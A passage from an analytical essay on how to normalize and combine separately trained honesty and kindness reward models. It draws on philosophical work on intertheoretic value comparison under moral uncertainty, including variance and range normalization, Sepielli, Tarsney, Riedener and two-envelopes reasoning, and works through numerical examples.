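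Two of the rules treat mirror-image theories unequally. Suppose one theory values nine options at 0 and one at −10, and a second values nine at 0 and one at +10. The gap between best and mean is 1 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so equalizing that gap makes differences on the first count nine times as much. Equalizing the gap between mean and worst favors the second theory by the same factor. The other four rules treat the two theories alike.

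The case against range normalization involves Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits, where the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory classes almost every option as either permitted or forbidden, so range normalization makes the lie as bad as going from the best utilitarian outcome to the worst. Under this method, Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

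Equal variance gives the ban less weight than range normalization does, by an amount that depends on how common extreme options are. Suppose the ban forbids half of all options, and one option in a million lies at a utilitarian extreme while the rest have values near zero. The utilitarian standard deviation is then 10 million lives, and a lie counts as much as 20 million lives. With 1% credence in the ban, Sophie still must not lie. At that credence, equal variance permits her to lie to save a family of four only if fewer than about 4 options in 10 quadrillion are extreme. The case is therefore strong evidence against range normalization, but it supports equal variance much less strongly.

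### Two arguments for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first treats a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A theory that values all options equally never affects a decision, and all such theories lie on one diagonal line. The distance of a theory from that line can therefore serve as a measure of its influence. With two options, theories with values (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) lie at distances of 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. In general, if a theory gives n options the values vᵢ, the nearest point on the line has the mean m in every coordinate, so the distance is

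√(Σᵢ (vᵢ − m)²) = √n · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation. The published proof leaves out √n, which is harmless while the number of options is fixed. Equal distance then means equal variance.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Adding up the absolute differences gives the rule based on the median, and taking only the largest difference gives range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that someone with different mathematical tastes could choose another measure. In the example of the novel, straight-line distance leads to praise and the largest difference leads to the tactful truth, and it is hard to see why a mathematical preference should settle whether to lie to a friend.

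The second argument comes from the theory of voting, where a voter's power is the chance of deciding an election. Suppose that we don't yet know how someone will divide their credence among theories. Let S be the resulting weighted sum, and give a small extra credence p to a theory T that ranks option a above option b. This changes the choice between them only if S ranks b higher by less than about p · (T(a) − T(b)). If f is the probability density of S(a) − S(b) at zero, the chance of this is about

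p · f · (T(a) − T(b)).

Doubling the gap doubles the chance. To give theories an equal chance of changing decisions, we therefore have to equalize the mean absolute difference between options. But what matters to a theory's supporters is also how much better the new choice is, and on that theory the improvement is T(a) − T(b). Multiplying by it gives an expected improvement of

p · f · (T(a) − T(b))².

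The average squared difference between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equal expected improvement requires equal variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this version more natural. They tentatively prefer equalizing variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support.

One of the proof's assumptions about our ignorance is that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. This is false for completions, which compete only with other completions of the same prompt. Without this assumption, the same steps lead to an average over only the pairs that compete. If every prompt has the same number of completions, equal influence then requires equal average variance within prompts. The argument therefore supports the pooled divisor from the previous section better than it supports a variance over all completions.

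### Armstrong's less favourable verdict

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the same project, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that it was in a certain sense a failure, because no normalization was clearly better than the others in every way. Armstrong was surprised that range normalization, the crudest of them, had the best formal properties. Under every rule, the choice between two options can depend on which others are available, and a theory can sometimes gain if its values are misreported. The rules differ on three other tests.

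| Test | Range | Best minus mean | Variance and mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing all of a theory's values leaves its unit the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding an exact duplicate of an option changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Splitting a situation by an irrelevant detail changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Armstrong nevertheless finds the gap between best and mean the most appealing. An agent's job is to get from a random outcome to the best one, and it is unclear why the worst possible outcome should matter.

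Armstrong's biggest worry about variance comes from the third test. Suppose a theory values one act at 1 and another at 0, so the two possible policies have a standard deviation of 0.5. Now suppose that before acting, the agent sees whether a document is in blue or black ink, each with a 50% chance. There are now four policies, with expected values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.35. Equal variance would therefore give the theory about 41% more influence because the agent sees the ink colour.

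This happens because Armstrong measures the spread across whole policies. If we instead measure the variance within each situation and then average, we get 0.25 with blue ink, 0.25 with black ink and 0.25 overall, the same as before the split. A developer who pools the variances within prompts therefore avoids this problem, but duplicates can still cause others.

### Which options count, and how much

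Each of these rules needs a set of options. All except the range also need a measure over the set, which determines how much each option counts. Moral theories supply neither the set nor the measure.

An option nobody would choose can change the result under range normalization, just as the untrue insult did under equal variance. Adding the insult raises the range of kindness from 3 to 5, so a point of kindness is worth only 1.2 points of honesty, and the blunt truth overtakes the tactful truth by 1.40 to 1.37. Sepielli objects to Lockhart's principle for this reason, arguing that the ranking of two actions shouldn't depend on what else is available.

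Adding near-duplicate responses affects the variance of the scores but not their range. Suppose the policy samples a second version of the praise for the book, worded differently but with the same scores. The standard deviations become 2.71 for honesty and 1.38 for kindness. A point of kindness is then worth 1.97 points of honesty instead of 2.25, and the tactful truth replaces praise as the top-ranked response.

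A measure can prevent this by splitting the original's weight between the two versions. Sampling from a policy does so automatically, because each completion counts in proportion to its probability, however many wordings it has. But the measure then changes as the policy learns. If the four replies start out equally likely, equal variance favours praise, and training makes praise more common. Once praise makes up more than about 28% of replies, with the other three equally common, the tactful truth has the highest sum.

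Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject measures that shift in this way. They propose using a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would give to options before learning anything, so that later decisions and evidence cannot change the unit. A developer's nearest equivalent is the starting policy. Statistics taken from it would stay fixed, but they would also reflect the policy's habits. If the policy is nearly always polite, for example, kindness scores vary little, so dividing by their spread makes each point of kindness count for more.

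A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests counting only the favourite option of a randomly chosen theory. For the novel, that option is the blunt truth half the time and praise the other half. The standard deviations are then 3 for honesty and 1.5 for kindness, so a point of kindness is worth 2 points of honesty and the tactful truth wins. The insult no longer affects the result, because neither theory ranks it first. But a savage reply scoring 6.1 for honesty and −9 for kindness would replace the blunt truth as honesty's favourite. A point of kindness would then be worth about half a point of honesty, and the blunt truth would win.

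### Within one decision or across all of them

A narrow rule measures the spread separately for each decision, as Lockhart's principle does. A broad rule averages it over all the decisions someone might face and gives each theory a single unit. For a reward model, each prompt is a decision and its completions are the options. The sampling distribution is the measure over options, and the mix of prompts determines how likely each decision is. Z-scoring within each prompt is therefore narrow, and dividing by a pooled standard deviation is broad.

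Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad rules, mainly because theories can differ on which decisions are important. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and a narrow rule removes that difference. With only two options, a narrow rule removes the stakes completely, as it did for the two replies to the bereaved user, so the side with more credence always wins. Narrow rules can also give circular advice over a series of choices.

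Broad rules are harder to apply because they require knowing roughly where an option lies among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that people may need a different procedure for choosing. A developer does need a procedure, but has an easier task than Sophie, because scoring several completions for each of a few thousand prompts gives a good estimate of the average variance within prompts.

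Sampling can't determine what the mix of prompts should be. In the earlier example of the drug and the ribbon, with one prompt of each kind, pooling made a point of kindness worth 2.12 points of honesty. If only one prompt in ten is about drugs, a point of kindness is worth only 0.95 points of honesty. So a developer who adds trivial questions to the dataset makes honesty count for more in medical answers.

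Estimating a range is harder still, because Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit. For normally distributed scores, the average range is 2.1 standard deviations in a sample of 4 completions and 5.0 in a sample of 100. A reward that is always 0 or 1 has a range of at most 1. If honesty is 0 or 1 equally often and kindness is normally distributed, increasing the sample from 4 to 100 cuts the influence of kindness relative to honesty by about half. MacAskill and colleagues see an advantage in using variance because it can handle many theories that set no limits on value.

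### Counting noticeable differences

A rule very similar to adding raw Bradley-Terry scores has a long history in economics, though adding them may look like a failure to think about units. Edgeworth wrote in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), Argenziano and Gilboa derive this principle from an axiom about social choice.

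Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person detects with a fixed probability, typically 75%. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that person i prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) is greater than a threshold δᵢ. For smaller differences the person is indifferent, as most people are to one extra grain of sugar in their coffee. Society has its own threshold, δ₀. Their Consistency axiom says that when only one person's goods change, society must share that person's preference or indifference.

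A gain of δᵢ for any one person therefore has to bring society exactly to its own threshold, so it must be worth δ₀ no matter who receives it. For outcomes that differ by whole numbers of noticeable differences, the theorem gives

u₀(x) = c + Σᵢ (δ₀/δᵢ) · uᵢ(x),

where c is a constant. Each person's utility counts in units of that person's own threshold.

In a Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10 points under every principle. Counting these noticeable differences equally therefore ranks completions in the same order as adding the raw scores. The blunt truth gets 5.5 noticeable differences, the tactful truth 5.2, praise 2.7 and no comment 0. A 90% threshold would halve these numbers.

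For principles, half of the axiom is easy to accept, because if two replies are equally honest, the kinder one is better. The other half says that a difference too small to notice doesn't matter. This is less plausible, since raters may not detect a well-made lie, and it can do more harm because they don't. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that without this second half, society could give some people extra weight, or combine utilities in ways other than addition. The equal weights therefore depend on the less plausible half.

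Argenziano and Gilboa discuss another objection themselves. Suppose a wine connoisseur and a layperson must share an excellent bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur notices many differences between the wines, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better one. They reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, and that a model with several periods would count the layperson's future enjoyment. Reward models have the same problem with skilled raters. If a developer hires kindness raters whose judgments are half as noisy, all the kindness scores double. The sums for the novel become 6, 6.4, 6 and 0, so the tactful truth wins even though kindness has not become more important. It is unclear what future learning would correct this result.

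Yew-Kwang Ng had reached a similar theorem in 1975 from a different axiom, which is roughly that x is better for society than y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this allows society to take a cent from someone who doesn't notice and give it to someone who does. Ng later replied that the same transfer also increases their own sum. Ng regards the two results as equivalent, since the thresholds enter one through the weights and the other through the unit of utility.

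With two principles, such transfers can add up. If a writer revises the blunt truth six times, losing 1 point of honesty and gaining 1.2 points of kindness each time, the last version is no more honest than outright praise. At each step, only 73% of honesty raters would pick the earlier version, just below the threshold, while 77% of kindness raters would pick the new one. Ng's axiom therefore ranks each new version above the one before it. The raw sum does too, so anyone who objects to the outcome has to reject both.

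Ng also notes that Consistency assumes each person has separate goods and cares only about their own. A completion doesn't have one part for honesty and another for kindness, so Ng's proposed repair, which holds the other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods, suits principles better.

### Ranks instead of units

Alamdari and colleagues avoid a common unit by using ranks. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes every policy a point in a many-sided solid. For each person, they score a policy by the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that are no better by that person's rewards. Shifting or rescaling the rewards leaves this share unchanged. The score resembles the calibrated reward of Balashankar and colleagues, except that it ranks whole policies instead of single completions.

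One of their methods picks the policy whose lowest percentile rank across people is highest. They prove that some policy always reaches a percentile rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are and however much they disagree. Other methods add up each policy's ranks or count how many people place it in their top 10% or 20%.

The methods were tested on a simulated problem in which an inspector can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time and five people each care about a different one. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, the policy that maximized the lowest rank it received from any of the five people scored 0.02, and the policy that maximized the sum of rewards scored 0.44. Each person's penalties had a random scale, so the raw sum was bound to do badly. Equality was also measured on returns that ran from 0 to 1 for each person, so the evaluation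 itself relied on range normalization.

For the novel, the method chooses a policy that tells the tactful truth about 75% of the time and praises the book otherwise. Under each principle, this policy does better than about three quarters of all possible mixtures of the four replies. Tripling the kindness scores does not change the result. But about one friend in four hears that a weak novel is good, because the method compares averages across replies and does not account for how bad each lie is.

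The volumes also depend on which completions are possible. If we add 96 useless replies that score 0 on both principles, a policy that praises the book nine times out of ten and otherwise tells the tactful truth ranks above 99.9% of all policies for honesty. A language model can produce far more useless replies than that, so almost any sensible policy would rank near the top on every principle. Alamdari and colleagues say their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions.

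Bargaining rules such as Nash's, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, don't need a common unit either. But they measure gains relative to what would happen if the parties failed to agree, and it isn't obvious what that would be for honesty and kindness.

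## Arguments over whether a common scale exists

The rules in the previous section give each theory a unit without claiming that the theories really share one. A developer's normalization can get the exchange rate between honesty and kindness right or wrong only if a true rate exists. Otherwise, it can only be more or less fair, stable or convenient. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener, 2021) separates three questions: what a comparison between two theories would mean, whether any comparison is true, and what would make it true.

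### The sceptics

Many philosophers doubt that any comparison of value across moral theories is true. Riedener reports that Edward Gracely called such comparisons "essentially meaningless" in 1996, and that James Hudson argued in 1989 that rival theories generally have no common measure. Brian Hedden later used this problem to argue against weighing theories by their stakes at all.

The sceptics' reasoning is easiest to follow for theories that value different things. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* considers one theory on which only happiness has value in itself and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of them no value. Averaging their verdicts would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Tarsney, who rejects the sceptics' conclusion, gives a case in *Intertheoretic Value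 Comparison* that shows its appeal. Someone evenly divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent could kill one person to save several. If killing became the right choice once it would save seven lives, it is hard to see what would make the threshold seven rather than six or twelve.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) points out that a common scale is not strictly necessary, since dollars and yen have an exchange rate without a world currency. But people set that rate by trading, and it is hard to find anything that would set one between moral theories.

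Riedener answers the sceptics with extreme cases. Suppose you have 99% credence that only pleasure and pain matter and 1% that only beauty does. You can either give a million people long, happy lives but lose a small sketch by Paul Klee, or save the sketch and leave them to lifelong torture. Surely you should help the people. Given some standard conditions on consistent choice, this verdict implies a very loose comparison between the two theories. The loss of the sketch on the beauty theory must be less than 99 times as great as the benefit to the people on the pleasure theory.

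A sceptic who follows the most credible theory would also help the people, so the case doesn't refute that policy. Riedener's separate objection is that the merit of a risky option normally depends on both probabilities and values, and that difficulty in comparing the values is no reason to decide by the probabilities alone.

### Working back from particular judgments

Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 to start from dilemmas in which it seems clear what a morally uncertain person should do, and to infer the comparisons that would justify the answer. In the example of the weak first novel, the blunt truth (A) scores 6 for honesty and 0 for kindness, the tactful truth (B) scores 5 and 0.7, praise (C) scores 0 and 3, and no comment (D) scores 0 on both. Someone who gives the two principles equal weight and is sure that B is best must accept a rate between 1.43 and 2.17 points of honesty per point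 of kindness. Each further judgment can narrow this range. If they also prefer a reply that scores 4 for honesty and 1.2 for kindness to B, the rate must exceed 2.

Tarsney doubts that such judgments are reliable and adds that the method leaves the inferred rates unexplained. Gustafsson mentions a further complaint, which MacAskill made against a related proposal, that the method requires us to supply judgments about what to do under uncertainty when we wanted a theory to provide them. The complaint is less serious if we make the judgments in easy cases and then use the resulting rate to decide hard ones. The missing explanation matters to a developer because, without knowing why a rate of 2 suits the novel, nobody can tell whether it suits a question about medicine.

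### Rankings that both theories share

Andrew Sepielli suggested in 2009 that theories could supply a unit through what they agree on. Suppose that for three options x, y and z,

(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) / (u₁(y) − u₁(z)) = (u₂(x) − u₂(y)) / (u₂(y) − u₂(z)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the values on the two theories. The theories then agree about the relative size of the two gaps. Sepielli's method infers that they also agree about the absolute size, so that u₁(x) − u₁(y) = u₂(x) − u₂(y).

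No three of the replies about the novel satisfy this condition. A looser version uses a single pair that both models rank the same way, and the only such pair is B and D. The gap between them is 5 for honesty and 0.7 for kindness, so making the gaps equal means multiplying the kindness scores by about 7.1. The sums become 6 for A, 10 for B, 21.4 for C and 0 for D, so C wins and the friend hears that the novel is good. The two models agree that the tactful truth is better than no comment, but this doesn't imply that it is better by the same amount in both. The result is also fragile, because the multiplier comes from dividing by a small number. If retraining lowered the kindness gap from 0.7 to 0.5, the multiplier would rise to 10.

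Adding the untrue insult (E), which scores 0 for honesty and −2 for kindness, gives two more pairs that both models rank the same way.

| Pair with equal gaps | Honesty gap | Kindness gap | Points of honesty per point of kindness | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 5 | 0.7 | 7.14 | C, praise |
| A and E | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | C, praise |
| B and E | 5 | 2.7 | 1.85 | B, tactful truth |

MacAskill also raised this objection against Sepielli's stricter condition. Three replies might score 2, 1 and 0 for both honesty and kindness, which implies a rate of 1. Three others might score 6, 3 and 0 for honesty and 2, 1 and 0 for kindness, which implies a rate of 3. Both sets meet the condition, but the two rates can't both be right. According to Tarsney, Sepielli gave up the proposal for this reason.

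The same objection applies to a developer who fixes a unit with two reference completions, as in the looser version of Sepielli's method, for example by scoring a stock refusal 0 and a model answer 1 under each principle. The choice of pair then sets the exchange rate for every other completion. Using many pairs makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Adding up the gaps in the table gives 16 for honesty and 5.4 for kindness, a rate of 2.96. But someone still has to choose the pairs, just as the statistical rules need a set of options.

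### Shared content and a universal scale

Tarsney looks for agreement about what has value instead of agreement between numbers. Clara is certain that pleasure matters and unsure whether beauty matters too. A hedon is a unit of pleasure. An aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is

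hedons + (1 − p) · aesthetons.

Suppose an amusement park would provide 10 hedons, and a garden would provide 6 hedons and 8 aesthetons. Clara should choose the garden if her credence that beauty matters is above 50%. The exchange rate between hedons and aesthetons comes from the theory that values both, and Clara has no doubts about pleasure that could make a hedon worth more on one theory than on the other.

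Such links can form chains. A theory that values only pleasure and one that values only knowledge become comparable if Clara also takes seriously a theory that values both, as long as all such theories she considers have the same exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge. Tarsney acknowledges that shared words are not enough to make theories comparable. Clara might believe that pleasure's value is an objective fact if only pleasure matters, but that value is merely what people happen to care about if other things matter too. A hedon might then be worth different amounts on the two theories.

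Riedener asks what it means to say that pleasure would have had exactly the same value if beauty had also been valuable. Even if the claim makes sense, it helps only with theories that overlap, and Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may be few and small. Separate honesty and kindness models fit this approach poorly, because each set of raters judged one quality and ignored the other. A model of overall preferences could link them in the way that the pluralist theory links pleasure and knowledge. The exchange rate between honesty and kindness would then come from that model's raters, who had to weigh one against the other.

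MacAskill and colleagues defend a bolder view, that all moral theories are about the same quantity. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains the idea, which MacAskill first proposed alone, by analogy with electric charge. The unit of charge is a convention, but whether one object has more charge than another doesn't depend on the unit. On this view, two theories could agree on every ratio between differences in value and still disagree, because everything matters twice as much on one of them. Philosophers call the theory with the larger values an amplified version of the other.

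Gustafsson grants the universal scale for the sake of argument but objects that it only moves the arbitrariness to how credence is divided between versions of a theory with different amplitudes. The usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer one amplitude to another, so nothing can guide a person in making that division. Suppose a developer gives a share q of the credence in kindness to a version with tripled scores and the rest to a version with the raw scores. The expected kindness scores are then 1 + 2q times the raw ones, so choosing q amounts to choosing an exchange rate between kindness and honesty. If honesty and kindness are equally credible overall, the blunt truth wins when q is below about 0.21, the tactful truth wins when it is between 0.21 and 0.59, and praise wins above that.

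Ross suggested that amplitude shows in how strongly we should feel. On one version of a theory, a hangnail calls for extreme disappointment, and on another, mass torture calls for mild regret. Riedener doubts that the two versions disagree. If one person's feelings are all ten times as strong as another's, but in the same proportions, that person seems more emotional, not more accurate about value.

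### Building the comparison

A developer might reply that whoever builds the system can choose the rate. Riedener considers the corresponding view about moral uncertainty and objects that it would leave no grounds for criticizing any rate. For example, someone could decide on a whim that pleasure would be worth 113.27 times as much if beauty also had value.

Riedener proposes a middle position. On this view, a comparison between theories is shorthand for how a person should rank options while uncertain between them, and general norms for reasonable belief determine which comparisons are better. Three candidate norms are simplicity, changing one's beliefs no more than the evidence requires, and coherence, which means that beliefs support each other. The correct comparison is whatever careful reasoning under these norms would produce, not an independent fact about the rate that the norms help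 people find.

In Clara's case, the norms favour giving pleasure the same value on both theories. That is the simplest assumption, and it lets someone who has always believed that pleasure is valuable learn about the value of beauty without revising anything else.

These norms can also conflict. Suppose someone who used to care only about pleasure starts to believe that keeping promises, helping others and not harming them are what matter. The simplest comparison gives acts of kindness the same value on the old theory and the new one. But if breaking a promise is far worse than failing to help on the new theory, that shared value would imply that the person had overlooked something enormously important. The norm of minimal change therefore favours a smaller unit for the new theory. Coherence depends on how the person explains the earlier mistake. Someone who thinks they had failed to see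 harming as a matter of value should compare the theories differently from someone who thinks a lonely childhood had led them to idealize kindness.

The right comparison can therefore differ from person to person. Riedener accepts this, and also accepts that the norms will often fix only a range. A range can still be useful. If a developer could establish only that a point of kindness is worth between 1.3 and 1.9 points of honesty, that would rule out praise but leave open the choice between the blunt and the tactful truth. It is less clear how anyone would establish even a range for two reward models, because the norms apply to a person's beliefs and their history, and a network's scores have no such history.

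### Uncertainty without theories

Jennifer Carr argued in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) that a person doesn't need to compare theories at all. Carr's agents divide their credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option really is. If λ stands for a possible value of option a, and cr for credence, the expected value of a is

Σ cr(the true value of a is λ) · λ.

Every λ is an amount of the same thing, so the sum makes sense.

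Aboodi (2022) replies in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* that a person still has to arrive at hypotheses with a common unit. In one of Aboodi's cases, Extani wonders whether it is permissible to eat fish and trusts two philosophers, W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. He finds that each has published a function to maximize. Extani is thinking only about the two functions, not about theories, but he has no reason to believe they use the same unit.

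In another case, Inti is unsure because her own intuitions conflict. She first assumes that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns. On that assumption she gives eating the fish a value of 1, a neutral act 0 and avoiding the fish −1. Then she assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Her disappointment at missing the meal is just as bad as before, so avoiding the fish stays at −1, but eating it falls to −6. With a credence of 50% in each assumption, the expected values are

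0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−6) = −2.5 for eating and 0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (−1) = −1 for avoiding,

so Inti leaves the fish. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself and kept one unit in mind throughout. Aboodi adds that it would be equally justified if she called the two hypotheses theories. What matters is where the numbers come from.

A developer with two separately trained reward models is in Extani's position. Nobody fixed a common unit when producing the two sets of scores, and calling the models estimates of value instead of theories would not create one.

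### The two-envelopes problem

Inti's choice to hold the value of missing a meal fixed mattered, because when people are unsure how two things compare, which one they hold fixed can reverse their decision. Brian Tomasik gives an example in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. You can help either two elephants or one human. You give 50% credence to the view that all animals count equally and 50% to the view that they count by brain size, which the example assumes makes a human count four times as much as an elephant.

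| Held fixed at 1 | Valued against it | All animals count equally | Brain size counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the human | Helping the two elephants | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Helping the two elephants | Helping the human | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the human is the unit, helping the elephants is worth 1.25, so you should help them. But if the elephants are the unit, helping the human is worth 1.25, so you should help the human instead. The name comes from a puzzle in which a similar calculation seems to show that someone holding one of two envelopes of money should always swap it for the other.

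The reversal happens because the average of a ratio is not the inverse of the average of the inverted ratio. It can happen even when the ratios are very large. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* discusses a choice between an animal charity and a global health charity, in which the animal charity does 500 times as much good if pleasure is all that matters. Suppose the animal charity does 500 units of good and the global health charity does 1 in that case, and they do 1 and 1,000 units respectively otherwise. With equal credence in each case, the global health charity has the higher expected value, by 500.5 to 250.5. If its value is instead set at 1 in both cases, the animal charity's expected value is about 250, and the ranking reverses.

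A developer who is unsure about the exchange rate can run into the same problem. Suppose a point of kindness is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 points of honesty. If honesty is the unit, the average is 2.5, and praise has the highest sum. If kindness is the unit, a point of honesty is worth 1 or 0.25 points of kindness, for an average of 0.625. A point of kindness is then worth 1.6 points of honesty, and the tactful truth has the highest sum. The geometric mean avoids the conflict because it makes a point of kindness worth 2 points of honesty whichever unit is used, but it is not an expected value and would need a separate justification.

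Sometimes there is a good reason to hold one side of the comparison fixed. If you are sure how bad your own pain is and unsure only whether elephants feel as much, the value of helping the human is the same on both hypotheses, and helping the elephants is the better choice. This is Tarsney's method of shared content. If the hypotheses also disagree about how much humans matter, neither row of the table is right. It is hard to say which side would stay fixed in a comparison between honesty and kindness.

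### Choices that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson argues that methods that don't need to compare value across moral theories have a serious defect, which appears when a person makes plans under changing beliefs. These methods look attractive if such comparisons are hard to justify.

Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories. A new paper will soon raise your credence in one of them to 60%, and each theory is equally likely to be the one it supports. The choice you then face depends on which theory that is.

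| News | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours theory 1 | Partisan | 5 | 1 |
| Favours theory 1 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Favours theory 2 | Partisan | 1 | 5 |
| Favours theory 2 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If you normalize by range or variance over two options at a time, you choose the option that the more credible theory ranks higher, so you take the partisan option whatever the news is. You also take it if you follow your favourite theory, choose the option most likely to be right, or score options by rank.

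Now look at this plan before the news arrives. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will favour it. On theory 1, the expected value of always taking the partisan option is

0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4,

and the compromise is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures for theory 2 are the same. You can be certain that your plan has a lower expected value than the alternative, whichever theory is true. The argument never compares a value on one theory with a value on the other, so a sceptic can't dismiss it on that ground.

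The options here depend on the news, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a longer version in which chance determines the options separately. With the same credences, the expected values in that version are 5.3 and 6 on each theory.

You could instead settle on the better plan in advance and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence and gives one moment special authority over later ones. Another reply is to normalize over a wider set of options than those at hand. But the range and variance over all possible options are undefined for theories such as total utilitarianism, on which things can always get better. Normalizing over all the plans available at the start gives the right answer, but then the correct choice depends on options that are no longer open.

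The remaining proposal, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is to weight options by a person's fundamental prior. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what you should do now depends on probabilities you held in the past. This objection seems weaker than the others. A fixed prior gives a constant exchange rate between the theories, which is enough to avoid the bad plan. Suppose one unit on theory 2 is worth k units on theory 1. If the news favours theory 1, the partisan option has the higher expected value only if 0.6 · 1 is greater than 0.4 · 3k, so k must be below 0.5. If the news favours theory 2, k must be above 2, so no single k leads to the partisan option in both cases.

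Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value may be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, provided that it stays the same.

Training can go wrong in the same way even when credences don't change. In an invented example, a policy answers two equally common prompts. The developer converts the honesty and kindness scores to z-scores within each prompt, then adds them with equal weights.

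| Prompt | Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | G | 0 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 1 | H, a gross lie | −4 | 0 | −2.04 |
| 2 | J | 0 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | K | 1 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 2 | L, a cruel remark | 0 | −4 | −2.04 |

The highest-scoring replies, G and K, average 0.5 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness, while F and J average 1 for each, so the policy ends up less honest and less kind than it could have been. The gross lie widens the spread of honesty scores on prompt 1, so differences in honesty between the other replies count for less. The cruel remark does the same for kindness on prompt 2. Once the policy stops writing H and L, the z-scores of the remaining replies cancel, and training does not move the policy back towards F and J. A pooled divisor would be the same for both principles here, so F and J would score highest from the start.

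This argument against z-scoring within each prompt is better than any appeal to the true rate, because even someone who thinks there is no true rate should accept it. It also counts against a pooled divisor that keeps changing during training, although slow changes will probably do less damage.

### Where reward models differ from moral theories

Philosophers who compare moral theories usually assume that each theory includes an account of what is at stake, but a reward model's scores record how raters chose, measured in units of the raters' noise. In the earlier example of the bereaved user, the accurate reply led by 4.6 points on honesty and the gentle one by 1.1 on kindness. An error about a drug dose could produce the same gaps as one about a film, yet many people would want the gentle reply about the film and the accurate reply about the drug. The first preference requires a point of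 kindness to be worth more than about 4.2 points of honesty and the second requires it to be worth less, so no single exchange rate between the scores can satisfy both. A moral theory of honesty wouldn't have this problem, because it can treat a false dose as a far worse falsehood than a false date.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* makes a related criticism of a published system that ranks values in a fixed order and maximizes the reward for the highest one first. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. A weighted sum is more flexible because a large difference on one value can outweigh a small one on another, but this only helps if the sizes of the differences reflect what is at stake.

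In another respect, developers are better off than philosophers, because they can ask people to make the trade-off. Suppose raters who care about both principles choose B over A 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. A simple model of their choices is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(a · Δh + b · Δk),

where Δh and Δk are the differences in honesty and kindness score. The two percentages give a = 1.27 and b = 2.40, so a point of kindness is worth about 1.9 points of honesty, and the tactful truth has the highest sum. If these raters had been noisier in the same proportion throughout, a and b would both have shrunk and their ratio would be the same. Their noise therefore doesn't affect the exchange rate, although the noise of the original honesty and kindness raters still determines what a point means.

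The raters are closer to Inti than to Extani, because each weighs both considerations in a single judgment. As with the stated amounts of money, the rate comes from their overall judgment, not from the two principles. This suits developers who are adding principles because they believe in both. If the weights are meant to express doubt about which principle is right, the survey shows how people resolve that doubt, but not whether they resolve it well.

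The survey also can't repair scores that leave out the stakes. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the accurate reply about the film and 95% prefer the accurate reply about the drug. A model given only identical score differences has to predict the same percentage for both. With equal numbers of raters, the best fit is 62.5%, which is off by 32.5 percentage points in each case. The developer would have to let the exchange rate between the scores depend on the prompt, or ask the honesty raters how serious each falsehood is.

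A final difference is that a principle may have no scale at all. Developers often state a principle in one sentence, such as "do not deceive the user". *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* notes that right and wrong don't come in degrees, so a reward, which does, cannot represent them directly. The paper argues that using rewards to represent reasons instead is also a problem, because reasons come in different kinds and should be more than numbers that one can always add. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the sentence will still return 6, 5, 0 and 0, but the raters determine the spacing between these scores.

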